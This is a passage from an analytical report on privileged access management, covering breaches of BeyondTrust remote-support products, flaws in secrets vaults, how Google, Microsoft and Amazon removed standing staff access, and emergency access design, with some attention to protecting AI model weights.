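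Account-hours are a poor measure of this difference. If the forty engineers give up their own administrator accounts and share one whose password is in the vault, the standing total falls from 350,400 account-hours a year to 8,760, or 2.5 percent. Temporary grants bring it down to almost the same figure, 8,320. But the shared account always has its rights, and an intruder could get into it without going through the vault by stealing a session token, finding a password that an earlier login left in a server's memory, or taking over someone who can reset the account's password. With temporary grants, an intruder who takes over one engineer's account finds it without privileges 97.6 percent of the time. A shared account also makes the server's own log less useful, since every action appears under one name and investigators need the platform's records to tell who was using it.

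If the vault holds permanent passwords for 500 servers, a thief who copies the whole vault has 500 passwords that work until somebody changes them. If the platform only issues credentials for grants, the copy would contain about one useful credential, because the forty engineers have an average of 0.95 grants open at any moment. That credential would expire within two hours.

Vaulting is still the right choice for accounts that cannot lose their rights, such as the built-in administrator of a network switch or the owner account of a database. When everyone else's standing rights are removed, some of that privilege moves from many people to one program, because the software that grants rights needs permanent permission to do so. An intruder who only copies that program's data gains little, but one who controls the program can grant rights at will.

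### Why the platform is a target

A PAM platform can hold the credentials for most of an organization's important systems, and those systems accept logins that come through it. An intruder who controls the platform doesn't have to attack each server separately. The intruder's logins appear in server logs as an administrator connecting from the usual address.

Many platforms are also exposed to the internet so that outside contractors and employees at home can reach them. In February 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 10,600 exposed BeyondTrust systems that shared one critical flaw. Attackers can study such products in advance. BeyondTrust's working assessment is that one Chinese group selects valuable software and continuously uses AI to develop attacks on it, according to The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploited BeyondTrust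 Zero-Day to Take Over Remote Support Servers* (2026).

Two BeyondTrust products, Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access, appear in these attacks. In an alert to English health organizations, NHS Digital (2026) describes Remote Support as a way for staff such as help-desk workers to connect to remote systems. Privileged Remote Access provides just-in-time access to an organization's systems, so it is much closer to the platform in the engineer's example. Customers can use either product as a cloud service or run it themselves on an appliance, which is a dedicated physical or virtual machine.

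| Case | Product affected | Access that the flaw or key could give | Known timing | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury, 2024 | Remote Support, cloud version | Remote control of employees' computers | About 95 days of intrusion | Files and passwords taken from Treasury computers |
| 14 flaws, August 2025 | HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur | Varied, at worst control of the secrets service | Researchers found them | No attack involved in the discovery |
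| CVE-2026-1731, February 2026 | Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access | Commands on the appliance without a login | Listed as exploited a week after disclosure | Data theft and ransomware |
| CVE-2026-102764, August to October 2026 | Remote Support | Full control of the appliance and its stored credentials | 40 days from first known use to a fix | Internal documents stolen |

### The US Treasury breach

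In December 2024, the Department of the Treasury (2024) told the Senate that an intruder had stolen a key that BeyondTrust used to secure a cloud-based support service. With the key, the intruder could override the service's security, control employees' workstations remotely and read unclassified documents.

BeyondTrust traced the theft to a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists, in another company's application. According to The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025), the flaw let the intruder into one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts. The intruder obtained a key there to the Remote Support infrastructure in a second account, and used it to reset passwords that the support tool stored for its own users. The breach affected 17 customers. WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), a notice from the Western Australian government's security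 centre, relays the company's statement that no other product was affected.

An FBI agent's affidavit published by the Department of Justice (2025) dates the Treasury intrusion from about 2 September to 6 December 2024, when the vendor, BeyondTrust, changed the key. Cybersecurity Dive reports that BeyondTrust first noticed something odd on 2 December and revoked the key on 5 December, a day earlier than the FBI's date. The Treasury learned of the theft on 8 December, after the intrusion had ended.

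*Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (Bleiberg and Tarabay, 2025) describes a report in which the Treasury counted more than 400 affected laptops and desktops and more than 3,000 files. The intruders also got employees' usernames and passwords, and material on national security reviews of foreign investment. They did not get into the department's email or classified systems. People familiar with the breach told Bleiberg and Tarabay that one of the computers belonged to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen.

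Temporary grants for Treasury staff would probably have done little to stop the intruders, because the key could override the service's security. The Treasury also could not have rotated the key, since it belonged to the vendor. The intruders worked outside normal hours to avoid notice, so an alert for support sessions without a matching help-desk ticket might have caught them much earlier.

It is still unclear how far flaws in BeyondTrust's own software contributed to the Treasury breach. The investigation found two, CVE-2024-12356 and CVE-2024-12686, and CISA listed both as exploited. Help Net Security, a security news site, attributes the breach to CVE-2024-12356, whereas BeyondTrust attributes the theft of the key to another company's software.

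### Flaws in secrets services

In August 2025, the security company Cyata disclosed nine flaws in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk Conjur. An attacker could combine some of the Conjur flaws to run commands on the server without a valid credential. One Vault flaw also let an attacker run commands, but only after gaining high privileges in Vault. Other Vault flaws weakened its login checks, including its limits on password guessing and its second factor. Both vendors released fixes.

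These flaws affect the part of a PAM platform that most needs to be reliable, since a secrets service exists to check who is asking before it hands over a password. Encrypting the stored secrets offers no protection if an attacker can trick the service into decrypting them for the wrong party. A human approver would not have helped either, because programs request secrets thousands of times a day and the service normally releases them without human approval.

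### The BeyondTrust flaws of 2026

The February flaw, CVE-2026-1731, let anyone who could reach an unpatched appliance run commands on it without logging in. It affected older versions of both Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access, and Rapid7 lists its severity as 9.9 out of 10. A security researcher had reported it privately, so this time BeyondTrust could prepare a fix before attackers were known to be using the flaw.

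Customers of the cloud service gained most from that advantage, because BeyondTrust (2026) had patched their systems by 2 February, before it published its warning on 6 February. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 13 February, so customers who ran their own appliances had at most a week after the warning to install the fix before attacks began. The victims included financial, legal and healthcare organizations in five countries, according to *VShell and SparkRAT Observed in Exploitation of BeyondTrust Critical Vulnerability (CVE-2026-1731)*, a notice from RH-ISAC, a security group for retailers and hotels. The attackers stole data, and CISA acknowledged related activity that led to ransomware.

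In July, BeyondTrust announced two more critical flaws that could let attackers bypass the login on both products. Attackers could exploit them only with certain login configurations, according to SC Media's *BeyondTrust warns of critical flaws in remote access software* (2026). BeyondTrust had found the flaws itself, and Cal-CSIC's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Impacting BeyondTrusts Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access*, from California's state cybersecurity centre, reported no confirmed attacks. A run of published flaws in a product may therefore mean poor code, closer inspection by the vendor, or both.

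On 29 August 2026, a group that Google calls Armory Castle used the next flaw, CVE-2026-102764, to attack one customer's Remote Support appliance. BeyondTrust began investigating on 27 September, after news of an attack on another vendor's equipment and a warning from Mandiant, Google's incident response company. BeyondTrust released a patch on 8 October and disclosed the flaw a week later.

Coker (2026) reports in *China Espionage Actor Actively Targeting Critical BeyondTrust Flaw* that the intruders gained full control of the appliance, including access to every credential it stored or handled for users. They tried to extract passwords and keys from its store of secrets. Greig (2026) goes further in *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day*, reporting that they found a way to get every stored credential. Remote Support is sold as a help-desk tool, but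 it also served as a vault for this customer, so plans for protecting vaults need to include such tools.

Armory Castle also raised a compromised account's permissions from "No Access" to "Administrator", which let the group open sessions on the systems listed in the appliance. Temporary grants don't protect against this, because the intruder can edit the record of who has access. The group deleted logs, made changes that survived a restart, and took internal documents such as software inventories.

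The FBI affidavit lists UNC5221, Armory Castle's earlier name, as one label for the activity behind the Treasury breach. Investigators at different companies define such groups differently, so the shared name does not prove that the same people carried out both attacks.

### Keeping the platform away from the internet

If attackers can't reach the appliance, they must break into something else before they can exploit a flaw in it. After the October disclosure, Google advised organizations that might be targets to block incoming traffic to the appliance's public address. It recommended doing this at the firewall rather than in the appliance's own settings, presumably because an intruder who controls the appliance can change those settings. It also advised blocking outgoing traffic except to BeyondTrust's update and licensing services, which makes it harder to send stolen data out.

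A support tool for employees' laptops is hard to isolate from the internet because the laptops may connect from anywhere. A vault for server passwords has less need to be publicly reachable. Companies often put such systems behind a remote-access gateway, but gateways have flaws too, and Armory Castle has previously exploited gateways from Ivanti and Citrix. A gateway from a different maker still helps, because an attacker then needs a working exploit for both products.

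Moving to the vendor's cloud service spares a company from having to patch its own appliance within days, but exposes it to the theft of a key that the vendor uses for many customers. In February and October 2026, BeyondTrust patched its cloud customers itself, while customers running their own appliances had to check that they had the update. In the Treasury breach, one stolen vendor key exposed 17 customers of the cloud version.

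### Short-lived credentials and split master keys

Replacing stored passwords with expiring credentials reduces what an intruder can copy in one visit, but it helps much less if the intruder stays. Over the 40 days between the first known use of CVE-2026-102764 and the patch, the 40 engineers would open about 457 grants, and an intruder in control of the broker could watch or misuse every one. The intruder might also issue new credentials without waiting for an engineer to open a grant.

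Access is more secure when approval happens outside the platform that carries out the request. The server could require a signature from a separate approval service before accepting a session, much as Google's production systems require one for sensitive commands. An intruder would then have to compromise two systems. This only works if the server checks the signature itself, because a broker under the intruder's control could falsely report that the check had passed.

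Splitting a vault's master key protects stored data, but not a running service that an intruder controls. HashiCorp Vault encrypts its data and by default splits the key needed to open the vault into five shares, any three of which are enough to open it. After a restart, three holders must enter their shares before the service can read its data. Someone who steals a backup or a disk gets only encrypted files. But a running service must keep the key in memory to answer requests, so an intruder who controls it doesn't need the shares. All of the attacks on BeyondTrust's products involved running systems.

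Split keys also slow restarts, since several people may have to wake up before any program can fetch a password. Customers can avoid the wait by letting a cloud key service unlock the vault automatically. But anyone who takes over an account with permission to use that cloud key can then open a stolen backup alone, which removes much of the benefit of splitting the key.

### Logs that the intruder cannot delete

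Armory Castle deleted system, web and application logs on the appliance. If a platform keeps its only recordings on the same machine as its passwords, an attacker can steal the passwords and delete the evidence. FORSMILE's *【緊急】BeyondTrust Remote Support CVE-2026-102764* (2026), a post on a Japanese technology blog, relays Mandiant's advice to preserve firewall records and any logs the appliance had already forwarded elsewhere, which an organization will only have if it set up forwarding before the attack.

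The receiving system should let the platform add entries but not change or delete them, and the platform's administrators should have no control over it. Even then, an intruder can stop the platform from sending new entries or make it send false ones. The servers' own logs provide a check. If a server records an administrator login for which the approval service has no grant, either somebody has bypassed the process or one of the records is wrong. Software can compare the two within minutes, which takes far less work than watching recordings.

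This comparison would catch an intruder who opens sessions without approval, but not one who takes over a session during a valid grant. For model weights, a mismatch needs to cut the connection automatically, before anyone can finish copying the file.

### Planning for the platform's own compromise

Patching closes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who got in earlier. *BeyondTrust varnar för kritisk nolldagssårbarhet* (2026), from Sweden's national incident response team, CERT-SE, advised customers to treat internet-facing systems as compromised until they had investigated, and to rebuild them completely if they suspected an intrusion. Google also recommended rebuilding from a clean, patched copy when the appliance's status was unknown.

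After a compromise, the organization should first save the evidence and cut off the platform, then rebuild it, and only then change the passwords it held. If staff change them through the compromised platform, the intruder gets the new ones too. LastPass probably had a similar problem with its replacement backup keys.

Changing every password is slow without the platform, which normally does this. At ten minutes each, 2,000 passwords would take one person 333 hours, or about 42 working days. An organization therefore needs an inventory of what the platform holds, stored elsewhere and sorted by importance, and a separate tool that can change passwords in bulk. It should also look for accounts the intruder created, because these will keep working after every known password has changed. Staff need a way into essential systems during the rebuild, which is one purpose of break-glass access.

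### Is one vault better than many hiding places?

The attacks are a good reason to doubt that all these credentials should be in one place. But without a central platform, administrators still need passwords, and they keep them in scripts, spreadsheets, browsers and chat messages. At Okta, a service account's password was saved in an employee's personal Google account. A platform that rotated the password regularly could have made that copy useless before anyone stole it.

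Suppose a company keeps 200 privileged passwords in 40 places, five in each, and each place has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking its passwords in a given year. The company loses an average of four passwords a year, and the chance of at least one leak is 55 percent. If it moves all 200 into one platform with the same 2 percent chance of a breach, the average loss is still four a year. The chance of a leak falls to 2 percent, but a leak now exposes all 200 passwords.

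Whether it is better to scatter passwords or store them together depends on how much damage an intruder can do with one of them. If the accounts are well separated and each opens something minor, scattering the passwords limits the worst case. In most companies, though, an intruder can use one administrator account to reach others, so a 55 percent chance of losing five passwords is much worse than a 2 percent chance of losing 200.

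People also copy scattered passwords. If the password that opens the model weights is in three of the 40 places, the chance that it leaks is 5.9 percent a year. For that password, a single platform is the worse choice only if it is more than about three times as likely to leak as any one of those places. It might be that likely to leak, because well-funded attackers put far more effort into a platform than into a spreadsheet. But the company can patch, monitor and isolate one platform, and after a breach it has a list of the passwords to change, whereas nobody has a complete list of the passwords in old scripts.

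The benefit disappears if the platform's own administrator credentials are scattered across other systems. At Uber, the administrator password that the intruder reportedly found in a script gave access to the company's PAM platform. Administrator access to the platform should therefore require a hardware key and a second person, and no script should be able to use it.

The central platform is the better choice for most passwords, but not for the few credentials that open model weights, because changing them after a breach doesn't bring back a stolen copy. An AI developer can keep these credentials out of the general platform and give the servers that hold the weights their own broker and approval service, with no connection to the help-desk tools used to fix employees' laptops. This costs more to run and gives the security team a second system to patch, but attackers could no longer reach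 the weights through a flaw in those tools.

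## How large cloud providers removed permanent staff access

Permanent staff access is especially risky at large cloud providers because their staff maintain computers that hold other organizations' data, and because they have so many staff. Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) puts the number of engineers, product managers and designers at the company at more than 100,000. If 1 percent of them had permanent access to live systems, an intruder would have about 1,000 privileged accounts to choose from.

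Large cloud providers make too many changes for people to review a request for each one. Google and Microsoft have therefore automated most routine work and give staff temporary access only for the rest. Amazon does much the same, but it has also built servers that its staff cannot log in to.

### Google's Zero Touch Prod rule

Google wanted to prevent accidents as well as attacks. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes an engineer who means to shut down a service in a group of servers that no user depends on, but shuts it down in a live group because of a typo or a command entered in the wrong window. Another engineer writes a quick script to delete old data, but a wildcard error makes it affect every machine at once.

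The two Google engineers assume that 14 people share on-call duty for each service, so a company with 100 services gives 1,400 people potentially dangerous access. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^14 = 1.4 percent for one team, and

1 − 0.999^1400 = 75 percent for the whole company.

Each service is no more likely to fail than before, but the company can expect a major outage somewhere.

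Under the Zero Touch Prod rule, every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency route. Automation can also make mistakes, and faster than a person can, so Google gives each automated system only the permissions its task requires and limits how quickly it can change things. A separate safety service can refuse a change, for example if someone tries to stop a service that still has users or if several systems try to reboot too many machines at once. Czapiński and Wolafka argue that automation is easier to fix than people, because a company only has to correct a program once, while new engineers keep joining and can repeat old mistakes.

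To estimate the rule's benefit, Google's engineers reviewed a sample of reports on past outages and extrapolated to the rest. They concluded that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages in scope, and that this would have saved significantly more than the rule cost to adopt. The estimate depends on the engineers' judgment of what would have happened under the rule, which they were promoting. It also covers only outages and does not measure how many intruders or dishonest employees the rule would stop.

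### Safe proxies, step by step

Most of the work that people still do at Google goes through safe proxies. If the engineer with the broken server worked there, her repair would go roughly like this:

1. She sends the proxy a command, such as a restart of one program on one server.
2. The proxy checks the command against its rules. If the command is harmless, such as listing how much memory a service uses, the proxy runs it immediately.
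3. If the command is risky, the proxy asks a separate approval service, which notifies the people who can approve it.
4. A colleague reads the command and approves it.
5. The proxy runs the command and records who asked for it, when and why.

The proxy can also limit how much data a person reads. If it returns at most 100 customer records a minute, an intruder who wanted a million records would need almost seven days of continuous requests, which would give the security team time to notice. With direct access to the database, the same theft might take minutes.

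The engineers who run the proxy need limits too, because the proxy has the access that other staff have given up. An intruder who controlled the proxy would be in the same position as one who controlled a PAM platform's session broker.

### Google's No Persons controls

No Persons, or NoPe, is Google's name for its full set of restrictions on staff access to production roles, the identities that its services run under. A member of a role can read, change or delete all the data the role owns and run programs with its authority. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024), permanent membership risks accidents and abuse, but removing all access might leave engineers unable to maintain their services.

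Under No Persons, an engineer is only eligible for a role and normally works through a safe proxy. If the proxy has no command for what she needs, she can request temporary membership, which Google calls access on demand. She must give a business reason, and another authorized person must approve. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency. The membership typically lasts less than a day.

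That is a long time for someone who intends to steal data, and the role's full powers are available throughout. Google's main protection is that people rarely get such memberships. It calls them "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles but gives no number. For foundational services, on which the rest of Google's security depends, a security team reviews every grant to check that the access was valid. Google uses these cases to improve its tools so that nobody needs the same access again.

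Google reviews production software before deployment, which makes it harder for an engineer to access data through code. But some experiments have to run without this review, and a program might exploit a flaw to break into a sensitive service on the same machine. Google sorts its programs into four classes of sensitivity and tries to run each class on separate machines. It never runs foundational services alongside anything else.

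Google Cloud lists the database services Cloud SQL and Spanner among those with the strictest settings. Other services were still adopting these settings in June 2024. Even for foundational services, Google keeps one exception to the approval rule, an emergency route for when it is locked out of its own systems.

### Microsoft's Lockbox, from request to expiry

Under Microsoft's zero standing access policy, the staff who run Microsoft 365, its email and office services, have no permanent access to the live systems or customers' data. When they need access, they request it through an internal system called Lockbox.

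Microsoft lists six conditions for approval. The engineer must qualify for a service team account and belong to the Lockbox role for that kind of work, which requires a manager's approval. The resource must be within the engineer's area of work, and the time requested must not exceed the maximum. The engineer must also have a legitimate business reason and a manager's approval for this particular request. Software can check most of these conditions, but the manager still has to judge whether the reason is legitimate.

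Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has a similar just-in-time system. Access depends on the scope of the resource, the permissions requested, and whether the engineer uses multifactor authentication or an isolated identity (an account separate from everyday work). Microsoft may also require approval from someone such as a support lead, depending on the rule, so some requests appear to need no human approver inside Microsoft.

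Once Lockbox grants access to Microsoft 365, an engineer who needs a remote desktop must use a special laptop with no email, no working USB ports and limited web browsing. The laptop connects through a gateway that requires a smart card, disconnects idle sessions after 15 minutes and signs everyone out after 24 hours. Other engineers type commands into a restricted interface that offers only the commands matching their approved access. For example, an engineer might be able to view a mailbox's settings but not change them. Lockbox withdraws access when the approved time is up.

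Google found separate administrator computers expensive and easy to neglect, but Microsoft has made them compulsory. Microsoft says it distributed more than 15,000 locked-down devices in three months in 2024, and that by November 2025 all staff access to production required one. Separate computers were the most effective measure in the earlier model of an attacker who waits on an engineer's everyday laptop.

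### What Microsoft's progress figures measure

Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, in November 2023. It expanded the program after the Cyber Safety Review Board criticized the company over the stolen signing key, and at one point dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to it. The latest figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), and most earlier ones come from *Securing our future* (2025) and the company's other progress reports.

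| Measure | Earlier figure | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logins with a second factor that resists phishing | 92% of employee accounts, April 2025 | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Credentials that cannot be used across security boundaries | About 94%, April 2025 | 98.7% |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000, September 2024 | 1.4 million |

The figures in the first row measure slightly different things because Microsoft switched from counting accounts to counting user-device pairs. Removing unused applications matters because Russian hackers used a forgotten test application in the email breach Microsoft discovered in January 2024. A related effort to reduce the privileges of applications still in use was 78 percent complete in November 2025.

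None of these figures shows how many employees still have standing privilege. In 2024 Microsoft built a system to find permanent access to production resources and remove it automatically or flag it for investigation. Microsoft also removed permanent administrator rights from two groups who managed Azure DevOps, the service that stores its source code. So some staff outside the Microsoft 365 policy had kept permanent access until then, and Microsoft expected to find more. By November 2025 it reported that it had reduced permanent access to its source code systems and required just-in-time elevation there, but it again gave no number.

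The program as a whole is unfinished. It had 28 objectives in April 2025. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their targets, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress.

### Amazon's servers without a login

AWS rents out virtual machines through its EC2 service. Each physical server runs several virtual machines, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. On a typical server, an administrator who logs in to the hypervisor has full access to the system. Amazon removed that login with its Nitro System, which underlies every EC2 machine launched since the beginning of 2018, according to AWS (2024).

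AWS's Nitro System moves storage, networking and overall control onto separate cards that Amazon designed. A security chip protects the server's built-in software from unauthorized changes. The hypervisor is a small program with no command line or remote login, so even the most senior administrator cannot grant someone a login as an exception. Staff who maintain a server can send it only a limited set of commands, and AWS states that none of these commands gives access to customers' data on the server.

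An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop can wait for the engineer to receive temporary access, then take over the session. Engineers never open sessions on Amazon's Nitro servers, so the attacker would have to change the servers' software instead. These servers accept only tested and signed software from an automated deployment service, which makes the people who write, approve and sign that software the ones to protect.

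Without staff access to the servers, Amazon's engineers sometimes cannot diagnose an unusual fault on the affected machine and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test equipment. The design probably suits EC2 better than a research laboratory, because Amazon runs the same small set of programs on a huge number of servers and can test them thoroughly. Researchers who change their code every day need to look inside a machine when it fails.

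AWS names several other services, including its encryption key service, that give its operators no technical means of reaching customer data. Elsewhere, staff still have access, but they get short-lived credentials and need several people's approval for sensitive operations. Separate teams run Amazon's access control and monitoring systems, which are independent of each other, so that the people who can grant access cannot also hide its use.

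Nitro also restricts only Amazon's staff. A company that rents a virtual machine still decides which of its own employees can log in to it. If an AI developer keeps model weights on an EC2 machine and gives forty engineers permanent administrator rights, Nitro does not limit their access. Amazon offers a separate feature, Nitro Enclaves, for customers who want to protect data from their own administrators. An enclave has no remote login, and the customer can check that it is running the approved program before releasing any secrets to it.

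### Asking the customer's permission

A Microsoft or Google customer can require the provider's engineers to get its approval before they see its data. Under Microsoft's Customer Lockbox for Azure, an engineer's request goes through Microsoft's internal checks and then to the customer. The customer's approver gets an email, can read the support ticket behind the request, and has four days to answer. If nobody answers, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

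Customer Lockbox works awkwardly with just-in-time elevation on the customer's side, because it recognizes only approvers whose roles were active before it began processing the request. Subscription owners who are only eligible for their roles have to activate them in advance, even though Microsoft decides when to send the request. Microsoft offers a separate approver role, which a customer could assign permanently without giving the approver an owner's powers.

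Google's version is Access Approval. Google also offers Access Transparency, which gives customers a log of staff access, and Key Access Justifications, which provides a reason each time Google uses an encryption key that the customer controls. Google's own tools run some checks before the customer sees anything. According to Google Cloud, an employee cannot justify access with a support ticket that is closed or not directly linked to the employee. Microsoft's elevation tool for customers, by comparison, accepts invented ticket numbers. Amazon says its support staff have no access to customers' data, and it lets customers disable the roles that support staff use.

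Both approval tools have exceptions. Microsoft does not ask the customer in these cases:

- An emergency requires urgent action, such as restoring a service, preventing data loss or investigating a security incident.
- An engineer sees customer data by accident while working on something else, for example in a recording of network traffic.
- A government or other outside party makes a legal demand for the data.

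During an outage, Google's engineers can also access data without the customer's approval, but only if they are on the resource's access list. Google Cloud says its tools log this access, and customers of supported services can see the log during the outage.

The emergency exception is reasonable, because few customers would want to lose data because an approver was asleep. But it also lets the provider decide when the customer's approval is needed. A malicious engineer would have a reason to call a request urgent, because only the provider's own approvers could then refuse it. Outside emergencies, a customer can easily refuse an engineer who cites a ticket that nobody opened, but it is much harder to tell whether a genuine fault requires the access requested.

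### Escorts who could not judge the work

In July 2025, ProPublica, a US investigative news organization, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft met the rule by hiring US workers with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to enter the foreign engineers' commands for them.

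An engineer in China would open a ticket, and an escort in the US would pick it up and join the engineer on a video call. The engineer would briefly explain the task and send the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor advertised the escort job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

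Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, escorts "would have no idea". An escort who still had the job said much the same. NIST standards for on-site maintenance require escorts to be "technically qualified" because they can't supervise work they don't understand.

The escorts could have read every line of each request and still not known what it did, so the volume of requests does not explain the problem. At the contractor that placed the advertisement, about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Each escort therefore had perhaps one every working day or two, besides any work for engineers elsewhere.

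The arrangement would have looked excellent by the usual measures, because the engineers in China had no standing privilege, held no temporary grants and never touched the system, and a second person was present for every command. As with a safe proxy, one party decided what to do and another carried it out. But a safe proxy accepts only commands that its designers understood in advance or that a qualified colleague has approved, while an escort could paste in almost anything.

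Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that Lockbox added a review by an employee in the US. Microsoft declined to explain how that review worked. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, pointed to audit logs and other safeguards and called the remaining risk minimal. Nobody has shown that an engineer used the arrangement to attack the government. Erickson said the arrangement is valuable because it provides "a recording and a witness", which helps investigators more than it stops an attack.

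Microsoft later announced that it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department, but declined to say whether it would keep using escorts. According to ProPublica, the company also confirmed a similar arrangement in another of its government clouds. In September 2025 the department banned its cloud suppliers from using staff based in China. It also required them, ProPublica reported, to keep a digital record of any maintenance by foreign engineers, though such a record helps only if someone who understands the commands reads it.

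### What outsiders have checked

Nearly everything known about these controls comes from the companies that run them. The strength of the evidence varies a good deal.

| Provider's statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Google's rule could have prevented or reduced 13% of outages in scope | Google engineers' review of past outages |
| Google's staff cannot reach foundational services alone, except in a lockout | Google's description, and audits that it says its cloud products undergo |
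| Microsoft 365 staff have no standing privileged access | Microsoft's policy, and audits that it says cover its controls |
| Nobody can log in to a Nitro server | Design review by NCC Group, paid for by AWS |
| Nitro's newest software keeps virtual machines apart | Computer-checked proof |

Nitro has had the most specific outside review. AWS hired the security company NCC Group in late 2022 to examine the system's architecture and particular security claims (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori) lists seven claims that the review supported, including that no employee can log in to a server, that no administrative command can reach customers' content, and that no employee can put code directly onto a server. NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design". This finding concerns Amazon's design and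 does not establish that every server in its data centres matches it.

Amazon added stronger evidence in 2026 with the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the system that separates virtual machines. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof that, among other things, no information flows between virtual machines without authorization. The proof covers leaks between customers' machines, so it doesn't establish what Amazon's staff can do by other routes. Saidi, an AWS vice president, writes that the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

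Microsoft says that SOC 2 audits, in which outside accountants examine a company's security controls, validate how it controls access to customer data. These audits can catch a company that ignores its own rules, but an auditor working from an incomplete description can miss a whole practice. Microsoft said it had described the escorts to the government in its authorization documents, which outside auditors and several agencies would in theory have reviewed. ProPublica then obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Defense Department and found that it didn't mention operations in China or foreign engineers. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said he had not known about the arrangement and probably should have.

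### The order of work for a smaller organization

A company with twenty engineers cannot copy programs that took thousands of people. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* makes this point about Microsoft's initiative and advises smaller organizations to choose the few improvements that matter most to them. They can still follow the same order of work. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a talk by Rami, who helped build the infrastructure security program at the design software company Figma, starts with why people touch production, then covers how they do it, and only then what to do about it.

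A company should record why staff use their access before restricting it, because the reasons are easy to guess wrongly. When Google withdrew SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a server remotely, it first sent all connections through a central system that logged the commands and looked for malicious behaviour. Google knew that such monitoring reacts only after the event and that an attacker can evade it. Still, logs like these show which commands people use most, and therefore which tools to build.

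Suppose the twenty engineers log in to production 500 times a month: 200 times to read logs, 150 to restart a program, 100 to run a familiar database script and 50 for something else. If the company removes permanent access first, its approvers get 500 requests a month, most of them routine, and will soon stop reading them. If it first builds a log viewer, a restart button and a tool that runs reviewed scripts, they get 50. The new tools also need limits, because a log viewer that shows customers' data would still let engineers see it without approval.

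At Google, teams that always ran the same few commands got narrow tools that did only those jobs. Google prefers these tools because they are the safest and the easiest to audit. Teams that could not predict what they would need got a safe proxy, which lets them run an unexpected command once a colleague has approved it. A few teams that work on the lowest-level software kept remote logins, but only with another person's approval.

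Once staff have a better way to do their work, the company can make them eligible for temporary access instead of giving them permanent access. It makes sense for a small company to start with the role that could do the most damage, because it gains less than Google does from preventing accidents but can suffer as much harm from the theft of one powerful account. If each of twenty engineers has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage, the chance that any of them will cause one is only about 2 percent.

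Removing access too early also teaches people to evade the rules. Microsoft's 2024 report warns that developers and operators tend to work around security requirements that get in the way of their work. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how many people belong to production groups, how often the safety checks refuse a change, and how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. If emergency use rises after the company removes a permission, the replacement probably wasn't good enough yet.

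Google's engineers used remote logins both to make repairs and to learn how the layers of its systems fit together. Google has since ended remote logins to production machines for most of its staff, but development teams can still use them on test machines that run no live services. A small company can set aside one spare server for the same purpose.

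## How emergency access is designed

With zero standing privilege, an organization depends on the software that grants access. If that software fails, the people who could repair it may not have the access they need. Google therefore keeps an emergency access route even for its foundational services.

### When normal elevation fails

To get a temporary grant, an engineer has to log in, reach the approval software and find someone to approve the request. Logging in often depends on an identity provider, a service that checks users' identities for many other systems. Microsoft warns that an outage at the provider can keep administrators out. A phone network failure can do the same if they receive their second-factor codes by call or text message.

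The approval software may also be running but deny everyone access. Barrett and colleagues describe a bad update that wrongly denies access on a large scale, forcing staff to bypass the authorization system to fix it. Approvers may be asleep, or there may be no qualified approver, as in the Entra lockout described earlier. A company can also lose its last administrator. Entra blocks deletion of the last Global Administrator account, but if that account is copied from the company's own directory, the company can still delete or disable the original there.

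Circular dependence, where elevation needs the system that has failed, is harder to plan for. Suppose normal access is unavailable for 0.1 percent of the year, or 8.8 hours, and the emergency route fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both routes are down together for about five minutes a year. If half of the normal route's failures also disable the emergency route because both use the same network, they are down together for about 4.4 hours a year.

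### Facebook's lockout in 2021

On 4 October 2021, a Facebook engineer ran a maintenance command to check the capacity of the network connecting the company's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command disconnected all of them, and a bug kept the company's checking tool from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, then automatically withdrew from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres.

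Facebook's engineers couldn't connect in the normal way. Their out-of-band network, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main network fails, was also down, for reasons Facebook did not explain. The loss of DNS also broke many of their diagnostic tools. Employees' digital badges stopped opening office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where strict building security and hardware designed to be hard to modify slowed them down. Facebook's services were unavailable for more than seven hours, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes.

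Facebook had rehearsed losing a whole region but never the network between its data centres. It concluded that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That seems reasonable, but a truly independent second network would probably have shortened the outage without making the data centres easier to enter.

### Cloudflare's outages in 2025

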